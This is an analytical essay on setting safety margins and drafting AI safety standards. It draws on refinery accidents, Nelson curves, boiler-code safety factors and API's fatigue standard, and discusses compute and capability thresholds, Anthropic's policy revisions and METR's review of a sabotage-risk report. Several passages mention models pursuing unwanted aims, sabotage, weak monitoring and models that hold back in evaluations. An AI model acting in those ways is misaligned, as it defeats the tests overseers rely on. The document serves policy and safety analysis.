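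A hypothetical case illustrates how misleading the silence can be. Suppose 50 vessels operate in one region below the curve and each has a 10 per cent chance of damage. Inspectors recognise one damaged vessel in four, and companies report half of what the inspectors find. The chance that any one vessel leads to a report is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0125, so the chance of no reports at all is:

**(1 − 0.0125)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53, or 53 per cent**

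The region would more likely than not look safe, although about five vessels in it would be cracking. If inspectors found all the damage and companies reported it, the chance of seeing no failures in the region would be only about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰). To interpret a lack of reported failures, a committee has to know how many cases people examined and how likely they were to notice a failure.

### API's defence and the 2016 revision

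The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Public Comments CSB's Draft Tesoro Anacortes Refinery Investigation Report* sets out API's objections to the Board's conclusion beside the Board's replies. API argued that it was wrong to call the curve inaccurate, because refineries had recorded few incidents with carbon steel in countless hours of operation since 1970. It added that some of the eight other cases might have had a different cause. API also argued that a flat limit at 400°F made no scientific sense, because the damage depends on the combination of temperature and hydrogen pressure.

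API's most detailed objection was to the temperature model. The Board had modelled ten days of operation from the last three years of the exchanger's life, and had to guess how deposits were distributed among the exchangers. API calculated that if all the deposits were in the first exchanger of the bank, the fluid entering the middle exchanger, the one that burst, would have been 80 to 100°F hotter. API also pointed to temperatures in the *Anacortes NHT Investigation Report* (2011) that were above the curve. The Board replied that workers had taken those readings to correct thickness measurements, and that nobody knew how accurate the readings were.

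API may be right that the hottest weld ran above the curve. The Board accepted that it would have if all the deposits were in the first exchanger, but the coldest damaged weld would still have been well below the curve. API's argument from the small number of incidents is weaker, because it depends on inspectors having found the damage. And if the exchanger did run above the curve, nobody at the refinery could have known, because the guidance didn't require companies to measure the temperature the limit depended on.

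In 2016 API added a second curve for carbon steel with welds that had not been heat-treated. The new curve is about 50°F lower than the old one, according to AFPM, a refiners' trade association, and lies below 13 newly reported failures. API had corrected the chart by the same method that produced the original. In its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the Board classed the response as "Unacceptable Action" because the new curve still permitted conditions in which the Board believed the Anacortes steel had cracked. API answered that companies design equipment with a further 50°F margin below the curve, but API's document did not specify that margin, which would not have applied to old equipment.

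Sutton later reported, in *Reassessing Equipment in High-Temperature Hydrogen Service Using the New Time-Dependent Nelson Curves*, that the 2016 lines correspond to failure after about 20 years of service, assuming average steel. The chart did not specify a service time, so some of the vessels that seemed to confirm the curve may not have been in service long enough to crack. Sutton's firm helped to develop the new curves and sells assessments based on them, but other organisations' work supports the 20-year figure. The planned ninth edition is to include curves for different service lives, drawn for weaker than average steel.

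### How boiler codes reduced their margins

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) took a more cautious approach in its first boiler code, of 1914. It limited working stress to one-fifth of the stress at which the steel would break, a design factor of 5. Engineers then had little theory of how cracks grow. The foreword to ASME's 1943 code explains that the rules were also meant to leave a margin for deterioration in service.

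| Code | Design factor on breaking strength |
|---|---|
| First boiler code, 1914 | 5 |
| Pressure vessels, Second World War | 4, as a wartime measure |
| Pressure vessels, 1949 | 5 |
| Pressure vessels, 1950 | 4 |
| Pressure vessels, Division 2, 1968 | 3, with detailed stress analysis |
| Pressure vessels, Division 1, 1999 | 3.5 |
| Pressure vessels, Division 2, 2007 | 2.4 |

The first reduction owed more to a steel shortage than to science. In the engineering forum thread *1949 Code Allowables*, jharris3 compared the stress that successive codes allowed for one common steel: 13,750 pounds per square inch in 1943, 11,000 in 1949 and 13,750 again in 1952. The steel's minimum breaking strength is 55,000, so these figures correspond to safety factors of 4, 5 and 4. A reply attributes the wartime figure to the need to save steel. Engineers disagree about whether that figure appeared in the main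 1943 code or in a separate wartime rule.

Knowledge played a larger part in the later cuts. ASME (1969) explains that a special committee had looked for ways to allow higher stresses without reducing safety. Because designers could now calculate stresses in detail and cooperative research had tested how vessels fail under repeated loads, the committee could replace part of a factor that "really reflected lack of knowledge". But it required designers who wanted the lower factor to do a more thorough analysis, with separate limits for different kinds of stress. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) likewise paired proposals for factors as low as 1.8 with changes to the design and construction requirements.

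A more dangerous use can have a smaller safety factor. MIT OpenCourseWare course notes give a factor of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers. The code requires extensive quality checks on nuclear components but far fewer on boilers, so the boilers' larger factor makes up for the missing checks.

### Finding an AI quantity that can have a margin

A safety factor of 4 is useful for a boiler because the danger of bursting rises with stress, which engineers can measure, and they have broken enough steel to know where failure begins. Even then, the margin covers only the dangers that engineers allowed for. The Anacortes exchanger burst within its rated limits because hydrogen had weakened the steel.

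Few AI measurements have these properties. If a company's threshold is 50 per cent on a test of hacking ability, a model that scores 25 per cent isn't necessarily half as dangerous. The tasks it fails may all depend on one skill, which the next model could gain.

| Quantity | Can people measure it? | Does danger rise with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Yes, and they can estimate it in advance | Loosely |
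| Score on a fixed benchmark | Yes | Loosely, and the scale stops at 100 per cent |
| Length of task a model can complete | Fairly well for software | Probably for cyberattacks and autonomy, less clearly for biology |
| Uplift in a controlled trial | Slowly, with wide margins of error | Closely, for the people and tasks in the trial |
| Skilled hours needed to defeat a safeguard | Fairly well, though testers differ | Closely for misuse, until somebody shares a method |
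| Tendency to pursue unwanted aims | Poorly | Closely, if anyone could measure it |

The number of hours needed to defeat a safeguard is probably the closest equivalent to a boiler's breaking strength. If skilled testers needed 2,000 hours and a company expects its most determined attackers to spend 200, the safeguard has a margin of ten. That margin is meaningful, but it can disappear suddenly if someone publishes how to defeat the safeguard. Uplift is the best measure of a model's contribution to harm, but trials are slow and most have been too small to give a precise answer. For a model that acts on aims of its own, nobody has a quantity that a committee could use to set a margin.

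### Computing power thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly chosen the quantity that is easiest to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which are the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. A common approximation for a standard language model is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

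Training a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text) would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's presumption would cover the model but California's law would not.

Both figures date from 2023. The EU's was close to the scale of the largest models of that year, and the American one was above it. The American figure first appeared in a presidential order that has since been revoked. Neither figure was based on a record of harm. Both also become less informative as developers learn to get more ability from the same computing power. A company can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model work for longer on each task, and a count of training operations would not reflect either gain.

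A rough limit is still defensible when little depends on it. If crossing it requires a developer to test its model and disclose the results, setting it too low creates some unnecessary paperwork. The same limit would be a poor basis for declaring smaller models safe, since that would repeat the refineries' mistake.

### Capability thresholds and shrinking buffers

Developers' own frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are more directly tied to harm but harder to test. A developer can allow for this by applying safeguards before it is certain that a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

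A safety buffer is the gap between the test result that prompts action and the level the company considers dangerous. It has to cover errors in the test, abilities the testers failed to draw out, and progress before the next test. Suppose the dangerous level is 50 per cent on a set of attack tasks and the company acts at 30 per cent. A model completes 14 of 50 tasks, or 28 per cent, so it passes. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 42 per cent. If better tools could add another 15 points, the true figure might be as high as 57 per cent, so the 20-point buffer was too small.

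Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training computing power adjusted for better methods, and for a sixfold buffer before the dangerous level. The October 2024 version replaced this numerical buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve. It also lengthened one testing interval from three months to six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed testing.

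Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development whenever the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic argued that stopping alone while less careful competitors continued could make the world less safe. It also said that evaluations often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI loosened its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a risk there, saying it would handle persuasion through other policies. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it met certain conditions, including publicly disclosing the change.

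These reasons differ from the ones the boiler committee gave in 1969. Competition is a real pressure, as the wartime steel shortage was, but it is not evidence that a model is less dangerous. Anthropic's difficulty with evaluations is a good reason to distrust a precise threshold, but on its own it supports a wider margin, because the boiler codes allowed smaller safety factors only when engineers knew more.

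### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now publishes overall judgements of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

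In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on their safeguards or alignment training. METR had reviewed Anthropic's earlier reports in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and again in March 2026.

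METR, however, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reassuring result from such a method is weak evidence. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident that the risk is low. The method would report "low" nine times in ten if that is true, but also seven times in ten if the risk is high. After a report of "low", the reader's confidence should be:

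**(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.84**

These probabilities are invented, but a rise from 80 to 84 per cent is small for a report of 186 pages. METR's reasons for agreeing also will not hold for long. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each more capable model reduces that protection, and nobody knows how much remains.

### Limits that a committee could write down

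| Question | Computing power thresholds | Capability thresholds | Numerical buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar results from independent teams? | Yes, with shared counting rules | Doubtful near the line | No, since there is no agreed way to size one |
| Link to less harm? | None shown | Plausible but unproven | Strong for pressure vessels, none shown for AI |
| Conditions of failure known? | Mostly: efficient training, copying, extra computing power in use | Partly: weak elicitation and models that hold back | Partly: fast progress, new tools and test errors |
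| Record of use? | Short | Since 2023, with frequent changes | Very short |
| Slower than revision? | No | The headings yes, the tests no | No |
| Ready to codify? | To trigger testing and disclosure | To trigger precautions, but not as proof of safety | The reasoning, but not a standard number |

For capability thresholds, the most useful rule would be to treat a threshold as crossed unless the company can show otherwise. This would sometimes burden a harmless model, and companies would complain with some justification. But it would give them a reason to improve their tests, much as the boiler code allowed a lower safety factor for better analysis.

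A committee could also require the company to attach a short statement to every limit, saying what it measured and on which version of the system, how many models it had examined below the limit, how hard anyone had looked for failures, and when the limit expires. Refineries that used Nelson's curves had no such statement. One might have shown that the carbon steel line had no service life attached and that nobody had measured the temperature at Anacortes.

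The size of a buffer could depend on how much checking is done, as it does for boilers and nuclear parts. A developer that gives outside testers full access might keep a smaller buffer than one that tests alone. Outside assessment across companies is already possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When a company loosens a limit, it should publish any new evidence about the danger separately from its commercial reasons, so that readers can see whether the company has such evidence.

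## Deciding who must agree and how firm the wording is

A committee that has a defensible limit must still decide whether companies "shall" keep to it or only "should". That choice depends largely on who the members are. People tend to write firmer rules for others than for themselves, and they can overlook harms that none of them would suffer. For example, a committee of AI developers might require outside testers to keep secrets but only recommend that a chief executive act on what the testers find.

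### How CCPS writes a guideline

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) had a 17-member subcommittee for its *Guidelines for Process Safety Knowledge Management* (2024). Thirteen members worked for industrial companies such as BASF, 3M and Saudi Aramco, and the other four appear to be consultants or suppliers. The subcommittee list includes no trade union, regulator or community group. Staff of a consultancy, PSRG, prepared the manuscript, and eight peer reviewers commented on it, including people from Chevron, the insurer AIG and the Institution of Chemical Engineers. CCPS did not ask the reviewers to endorse the book, they did not see the final version, and the acknowledgements mention no ballot.

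CCPS's supporting companies pay for most of this through contributions and volunteers, and the subcommittee members' employers supported their work on the book.

AIChE hopes the book will improve the industry's safety record, but in the disclaimers AIChE, the committee members and their employers all decline to vouch for its accuracy. Users accept the legal liability, and the publisher warns that the advice may not suit their situation. Companies might not lend their experts without such protection, so AI guidance will probably need something similar. But a company can't then cite the guidance as proof that its system is safe, because the people who wrote it don't guarantee that.

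A committee drawn from companies works reasonably well for a book on organising safety knowledge, since the companies have most of the experience and few people would object to better records. Such a committee is riskier when a precaution costs the companies money and other people face much of the danger.

### The fatigue standard after Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013), the operators were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts, some for as many as 29 days in a row, and did not realise that a tower was overfilling. In March 2007 the Board asked API and the United Steelworkers union to lead work on a standard that would, at a minimum, limit hours and days of work. It also wanted government, public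 interest groups and scientists on the committee, a broader mix than ANSI's process usually produces.

The union joined API's committee but left in August 2009. Occupational Health and Safety's *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard* (2009) gives both sides' accounts. The union complained that 22 oil companies had one vote each while its three representatives had three votes in total, and that API had excluded environmental and public interest groups. API said it had repeatedly asked the union for more representatives and had followed procedures that ANSI approved and regularly reviewed.

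API also accused the union of using the committee to gain leverage in pay and staffing negotiations. The union wanted a numerical target for reducing open shifts, which have nobody scheduled to work them and are often filled with overtime. API replied that one number would not suit every site. API may have been right about the union's motive, but the target could also have reduced fatigue. A party's interest in a proposal is a reason to check the evidence for it, but doesn't show that it is wrong.

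API finished Recommended Practice 755 without the union and published it in April 2010. It was the petrochemical industry's first guidance on fatigue, according to the Chemical Safety Board (2019).

### What the Board's staff found wrong

In the 2013 draft, the Board's staff counted 15 to 20 industry representatives on the early committee, one to three from the union and fewer than five others, so industry had roughly two-thirds of the votes or more even before the union left. ANSI's rules have typically been meant to keep any one sector below a third. The committee could stay under that limit only by treating each oil company as a separate sector, which the staff found hard to justify because the companies probably had very similar views on working hours.

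The staff also objected to how the practice used "shall" and "should". In API's documents, "shall" marks a minimum requirement for anyone who claims to follow the practice, and "should" marks advice. The practice said that companies "should" have a written fatigue policy, make a named manager accountable, assess staffing for risky start-ups and consider fatigue when they investigate accidents, but that employees "shall" tell their supervisors when they are too tired to work safely. Research shows that tired people judge their own fatigue badly, and API's own technical guide to the practice acknowledged this. The practice did not explain who would take over the shift of a worker who reported being tired, or what would happen to that worker.

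The practice set firm limits on working time, but they were loose. The technical guide linked working more than five 12-hour days in a row, or more than 60 hours a week, with reduced safety and other ill effects. The practice allowed seven such days in a row (84 hours) in normal operation and 14 during an outage. API justified this by saying that a company with a full fatigue management system could safely allow some flexibility. But the practice made most parts of that system optional and offered no evidence that the system would compensate for longer hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warned employers that consistently working to these limits would be unacceptable in the UK.

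The staff recommended the status "Open – Unacceptable Action". Occupational Health and Safety's *CSB May Judge API Fatigue Guideline Insufficient* (2013) reports that the Board scheduled a meeting for 24 April to consider it. ArentFox Schiff's *CSB Sharply Criticizes API 755 and Seeks Public Comment* describes the status as already decided, but it summarises a staff draft.

### API's defence, and the second edition

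API said in 2009 that its committees included people from government, academia, engineering firms and consultancies. It had also hired the consultancy Circadian to write the technical guide. The Board's staff agreed that API had advertised for participants widely enough by normal standards, but thought the committee had still learned too little from aviation, railways, trucking and nuclear power, where people had worked on fatigue limits for much longer.

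On adoption, API argued that sites differ, so each should set its own target for open shifts and review it every year with a group that includes workforce representatives. It also noted that it maintained more than 100 safety standards and practices, many of them cited in federal workplace regulations. This is a serious argument, because a voluntary document that companies ignore protects nobody. But wide adoption of a weak document can make a poor practice look respectable, and API's figures covered its standards in general rather than this one.

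An unbalanced committee can still produce a useful text. At the same time and for the same reason, the union walked out of a second API committee, which was writing a standard on process safety indicators, the measurements companies use to track how well they prevent accidents. The Chemical Safety Board (2013) nevertheless judged that the standard made valuable contributions and rated the response acceptable. The outcomes may have differed because measuring leaks costs companies far less than hiring enough people to shorten everyone's hours. If so, balance matters most for the clauses that divide costs and risks between the parties.

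Inspectioneering's *API Releases New Edition of RP 755 to Address Worker Fatigue* (2019) reports that API later revised the fatigue practice with a committee that included labour. API also invited staff from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board to the meetings. The second edition changed several "should" statements to "shall" and made it harder to get approval for the riskiest exceptions. Insurance Journal (2019) describes the limits on consecutive hours and days as tighter, while the Board describes them as simpler, clearer and more flexible. The Board closed its recommendation as acceptable in January 2021, nearly fourteen years after making it. It cited the new wording and the wider committee, but no figures on fatigue or accidents.

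Arguments over "shall" have come up elsewhere at API. After the Anacortes refinery accident, the Chemical Safety Board asked for firm requirements in another API practice, number 581. API kept its format and cited its internal style guide, according to the Board's *Status Change Summary* (2016), and the Board closed the recommendation, rating API's response unacceptable.

### Who decides in the AI bodies

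The bodies that write AI guidance differ widely in who can take part and who has the final word.

| Body | Who takes part | Who pays | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier AI developers, which consult outside experts | Presumably its members | The Forum; its voting rules are unclear | Issue briefs and technical reports |
| NIST | Anyone can comment on a draft | US taxpayers | NIST | Drafts and final guidelines |
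| UK AI Security Institute | Developers, governments and other partners | UK taxpayers | The institute, for its own texts | Research, principles and proposed practices |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other members undecided | Probably mostly industry | Undecided | Nothing yet |

The Frontier Model Forum resembles CCPS in relying mainly on companies' own experts. This works well for subjects where developers have the knowledge and broadly share an interest, such as protecting models from theft. Its *Foundational Security Practices*, for instance, recommends combining conventional software security with measures designed for frontier models. The Forum is less suited to deciding how long a company must delay a profitable release after a worrying test.

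NIST has the most open process of the four, but commenters get no vote. In March 2026, 18 civil society groups, including EPIC, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Common Cause, sent NIST a letter about its draft on benchmark evaluations. The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steered home buyers towards different neighbourhoods by race. It concluded that the most consequential decisions came at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, because an evaluation could follow the later steps perfectly and still miss discrimination.

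The groups asked NIST to make discrimination tests an explicit requirement and to involve legal and compliance staff in designing evaluations. They also asked for advice on what to do when a test reveals harm, which NIST's document lacked. The omission is understandable because the document was written by measurement specialists, whose job ends with a result, but a tenant or a job applicant would probably have asked about it first. The housing test described in the letter also showed the value of checking raw data by hand. People who did so found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

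Open comment therefore brought in knowledge that the drafters lacked, but it doesn't guarantee that they will use it. A committee can strengthen the process with little extra work by publishing a reply to each substantial objection, which would let outsiders see whether it rejected a point or overlooked it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release and expected industry to provide most of the money. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government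 oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It had apparently not launched by early December.

Its planned work includes standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had not set out its enforcement powers. Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. However, a federal agency supervises FINRA, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. Without federal supervision or compulsory membership, an AI company that disliked a rule could presumably leave or refuse to join.

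*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report by The Information, describes how government oversight dropped out of the plan for an AI safety authority. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies had still not decided who could join, whether the authority would run its own tests, or how to divide the work with the US government's testing centre. They did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round, although those developers might later have to meet the standards. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to smaller competitors.

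Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable because large companies can more easily afford expensive tests, and whoever defines a "frontier model" decides which rivals must pay for them. Including smaller developers, independent researchers and the public would reduce this risk. So would a rule that no single sector can hold a third of the votes, provided the authority counts all AI developers as one sector.

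### Two voluntary offers from governments

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent board-level committee review reports on the controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

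Meta and Nvidia both signed, although their leaders had opposed the earlier plan for a regulator. The lack of penalties and the broad wording probably made signing easier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the commitment a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also considers it a positive step in many ways, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A drafting committee could treat the text as a list of subjects on which six competitors will accept some obligation, then work out what each obligation means in practice.

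On 12 October, Britain's AI Security Institute set out the technical practices it considers most urgent and invited developers to help work out the details. The results could later inform formal standards. The institute said that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The invitation followed the prime minister's commitment to work towards principles and standards for secure and suitably transparent development.

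The institute is a good host for this work because it has no product to sell and has tested frontier models for three years. But it relies on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn has been under threat. It may therefore hesitate to recommend something the companies strongly dislike. Publishing their objections alongside its own replies would help.

### Five forms of wording

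Committee members who can't agree on a requirement in one form may accept it in another. They have at least five forms to choose from, which differ in what they assume somebody knows. The table shows a single requirement, to test a model for dangerous cyber ability before release, written in five forms. The annexes and numbers in it are invented.

| Form | The requirement |
|---|---|
| Prescribed method | The developer shall run the model 20 times on each task in Annex A, in an isolated network, with the tools and computing budget listed there. |
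| Required result | The developer shall not offer the model to the general public unless tests show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it takes over the network in Annex B in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. |
| Required process | The developer shall write a cyber test plan, have it reviewed by someone outside the team that built the model, name the person who will act on the results, and repeat the tests when the model gains new tools. |
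| Required disclosure | The developer shall publish the tests it ran, the number of attempts, the tools and budget, the results with their uncertainty, and its reasons for withholding anything. |
| Safety case | The developer shall give an independent reviewer a written argument, with evidence, that releasing the model as planned will not create an unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks. |

A prescribed method assumes the committee knows which test works. Compliance is easiest to check with this form, and results are comparable between companies. It fails when the test goes out of date, because a company can comply fully while its model gains an ability that Annex A doesn't cover. Developers may also train their models on similar tasks, which raises scores without providing much evidence about real attacks.

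To require a result, the committee has to know how to measure the danger and where to set the limit. The company can then meet the limit in any way it likes, which encourages better methods. But even with a perfect test, a model that meets the limit can fail. By the earlier calculation for clean trials, a tester needs 59 independent attempts without one success to show a rate below 5 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 2 per cent meets that requirement, but has only about a 30 per cent chance of getting through 59 attempts without a success (0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30). The company could run more attempts and allow for a few successes, but no number of attempts would show that the network in Annex B resembles a real hospital's.

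Committee members also tend to bargain over limits. The fatigue committee could draw on decades of sleep research, yet it chose hour limits that were, according to its own technical guide, at or beyond the edge of the evidence. An AI committee has much less research to constrain its choices.

Requiring a process assumes only that competent people who take certain steps will usually find the important problems. This suits a subject where methods change quickly, and most of the Joint Commitment takes this form. The process usually fails because people follow the steps without thinking, like the HAZOP chairs who read out guide words mechanically. It can also end without a decision. API's fatigue practice included instructions for workers to report that they were tired, but none for what anyone should do next. The example in the table avoids this by naming a person who must act, though it can't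 ensure that the person acts wisely.

Required disclosure, which California's SB 53 relies on heavily, needs the least agreement about the science. The committee has to know which facts a reader would need, and somebody outside the company has to be able to understand them and respond. If nobody can, the company can publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. Companies may also bury the important number in a long report or withhold too much on security grounds.

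### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the approach in 1965. Aviation, defence and healthcare have since adopted it. The approach fits regulation that sets a goal and leaves the company to explain how it will meet that goal.

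For the cyber requirement, the argument might run as follows.

1. The most serious danger is that a criminal with little skill uses the model to take over a hospital's network.
2. The model failed all 59 attempts on a test network. Outside specialists judged the network easier to attack than most hospitals' systems.
3. The testers gave the model better tools and more computing power than a typical criminal could afford, so the failures probably reflect its real limits.
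4. If the testers missed something, account checks and monitoring should reveal repeated attacks before many succeed.
5. The argument no longer holds if the company gives the model new tools, or if anyone reports a successful attack.

AI safety cases sometimes leave out the second and third steps, which explain why the test result matters, so reviewers can't challenge that reasoning. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument to connect them.

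Their broader criticism is that AI developers use the term "safety case" but have adopted only part of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case early in development and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests on many design decisions as well as the final tests. AI developers have mostly waited until a model is finished, then argued that testers could not find anything dangerous in it. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training runs address part of this criticism, since they apply before a model is complete.

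A safety case requires company staff who can build an honest argument, a reviewer with enough knowledge and independence to reject it, and an idea of acceptable risk that both share. The common failure is "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision that managers have already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. That is true of the method at its best, but a company under pressure to release may well produce a worse version. Requiring every safety case to include the strongest evidence against its conclusion would make that harder.

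A committee can combine the forms. For cyber testing today, it could make the process and the disclosure each a "shall", because they depend least on unsettled science. It could put the method in an appendix as a "should", to give companies a worked example to improve on. A safety case is worth requiring only where a qualified outsider will read it and can reject it. The 5 per cent limit should stay out until someone can show what it means for real networks.

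### Labels for the strength of evidence

A guideline can make weak and strong advice look equally well supported, since every clause appears in the same typeface under the same logo. Labels can correct this. Medicine has a widely used system called GRADE, in which clinical guideline panels rate their certainty in the evidence separately from the strength of their recommendation. An AI committee could use a simpler scale.

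| Label | What the committee has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Field evidence | Records of less harm where organisations use the practice | None yet for frontier models |
| Experimental evidence | Controlled tests | Attacking safeguards in combination as well as one at a time |
| Experience | Reports from several organisations that have used the practice | Reading transcripts of test runs |
| Argument | Good reasons but little data | Declaring the assumptions behind a threat model |

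Each label needs a sentence of explanation. For the safeguards label, the committee would add that the main experiment used two small models from 2023, so that readers don't assume it applies to current commercial systems.

The second rating, for the strength of the recommendation, is needed because weak evidence can still justify a firm rule. Nobody has run a trial to show that isolating AI agents during tests prevents harm. But because isolation is fairly cheap and the danger is real, a committee could reasonably write "shall" and label the evidence as experience. The fatigue committee did nearly the opposite, using only "should" for well-supported duties such as assessing staffing.

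Even a title can serve as a rough label. The UK government called its 2023 document "emerging processes", a weaker claim than "best practice". Labels on individual clauses are more useful because companies can see which advice to rely on and researchers can see which gaps to fill. Committee members may still choose overly strong labels to make their document look authoritative. To limit this, the committee could ask people who did not draft a clause to assign its label.

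### Recording dissent

When members can't agree, drafters often settle on a phrase vague enough for everyone to sign, such as "appropriate testing", and readers then think the members agree when they don't. The AI Security Institute describes a better arrangement, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science used in July 2026. The members published the practices they agreed on in a joint document, and individual institutes wrote about open questions under their own names, so the ten members didn't have to imply that they shared one view on those questions. Singapore's institute covered how to test whole AI systems, Canada's covered what evaluators should disclose, and France's covered what to do first when money is short.

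A committee can go further and print objections beside the clause they concern. For the three objectors in the earlier example of a committee of twenty, the published text could include a note like this:

> Three of twenty members object to this clause because they believe the test misses attacks that several AI agents carry out together. The majority replies that no reliable test of such attacks exists yet. Both sides agree that a trial on a simulated company network would help settle the question. The committee will review the clause within six months.

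The majority gives up very little by including the note, since the clause still stands. A company that uses many agents learns that the test may not be enough for it, and a researcher learns which experiment to run. If the three turn out to be right, the committee already has their reasoning on file. CCPS gives readers much less of this information, because its acknowledgements name the peer reviewers but don't describe any objections they made.

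Recorded dissent might also keep an outnumbered group from leaving the process. The Steelworkers had three votes against 22, and leaving was the most visible protest available to them. A signed objection in the published practice would have shown their evidence on working hours to every refinery manager who read it. They still would not have gotten the limits they wanted, and they might have walked out anyway.

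A company could abuse the right to dissent by objecting to every costly clause and later citing its own objections as a reason to ignore the guideline. The committee should accept only dissents that give a reason and name the evidence that would change the objector's mind. It should also make clear that a company claiming to follow the document must meet the disputed clauses too. Employees of AI companies may need to dissent anonymously, in which case the chair can confirm that the objector is a member. If half the committee dissents from a clause, there is no consensus to publish, and the subject belongs on the list of open questions.

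## Preventing weak guidance from becoming fixed

A dissent printed beside a clause helps only if somebody can still change the clause. That becomes harder once regulators, courts or customers rely on the clause, and the drafters don't control who relies on it.

### How voluntary text gains legal force

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe the usual American route, in which experts in an industry settle on a practice informally, a private standards body writes it up, and a law then refers to the result. EU legislators often pass a general duty first and leave standards bodies to fill in the detail. Both routes have drawbacks. Employees of the regulated companies make up much of the committee that writes the standard, and the finished standard can cost hundreds of dollars to read.

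The US process safety rule requires employers to show that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", but it doesn't refer to any particular document. OSHA (2015), the workplace safety regulator, counts three provisions that use or imply the phrase. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' appeals, has noted that neither the rule nor its preamble defines the phrase. An appendix gives only examples, such as consensus standards and technical reports from engineering societies.

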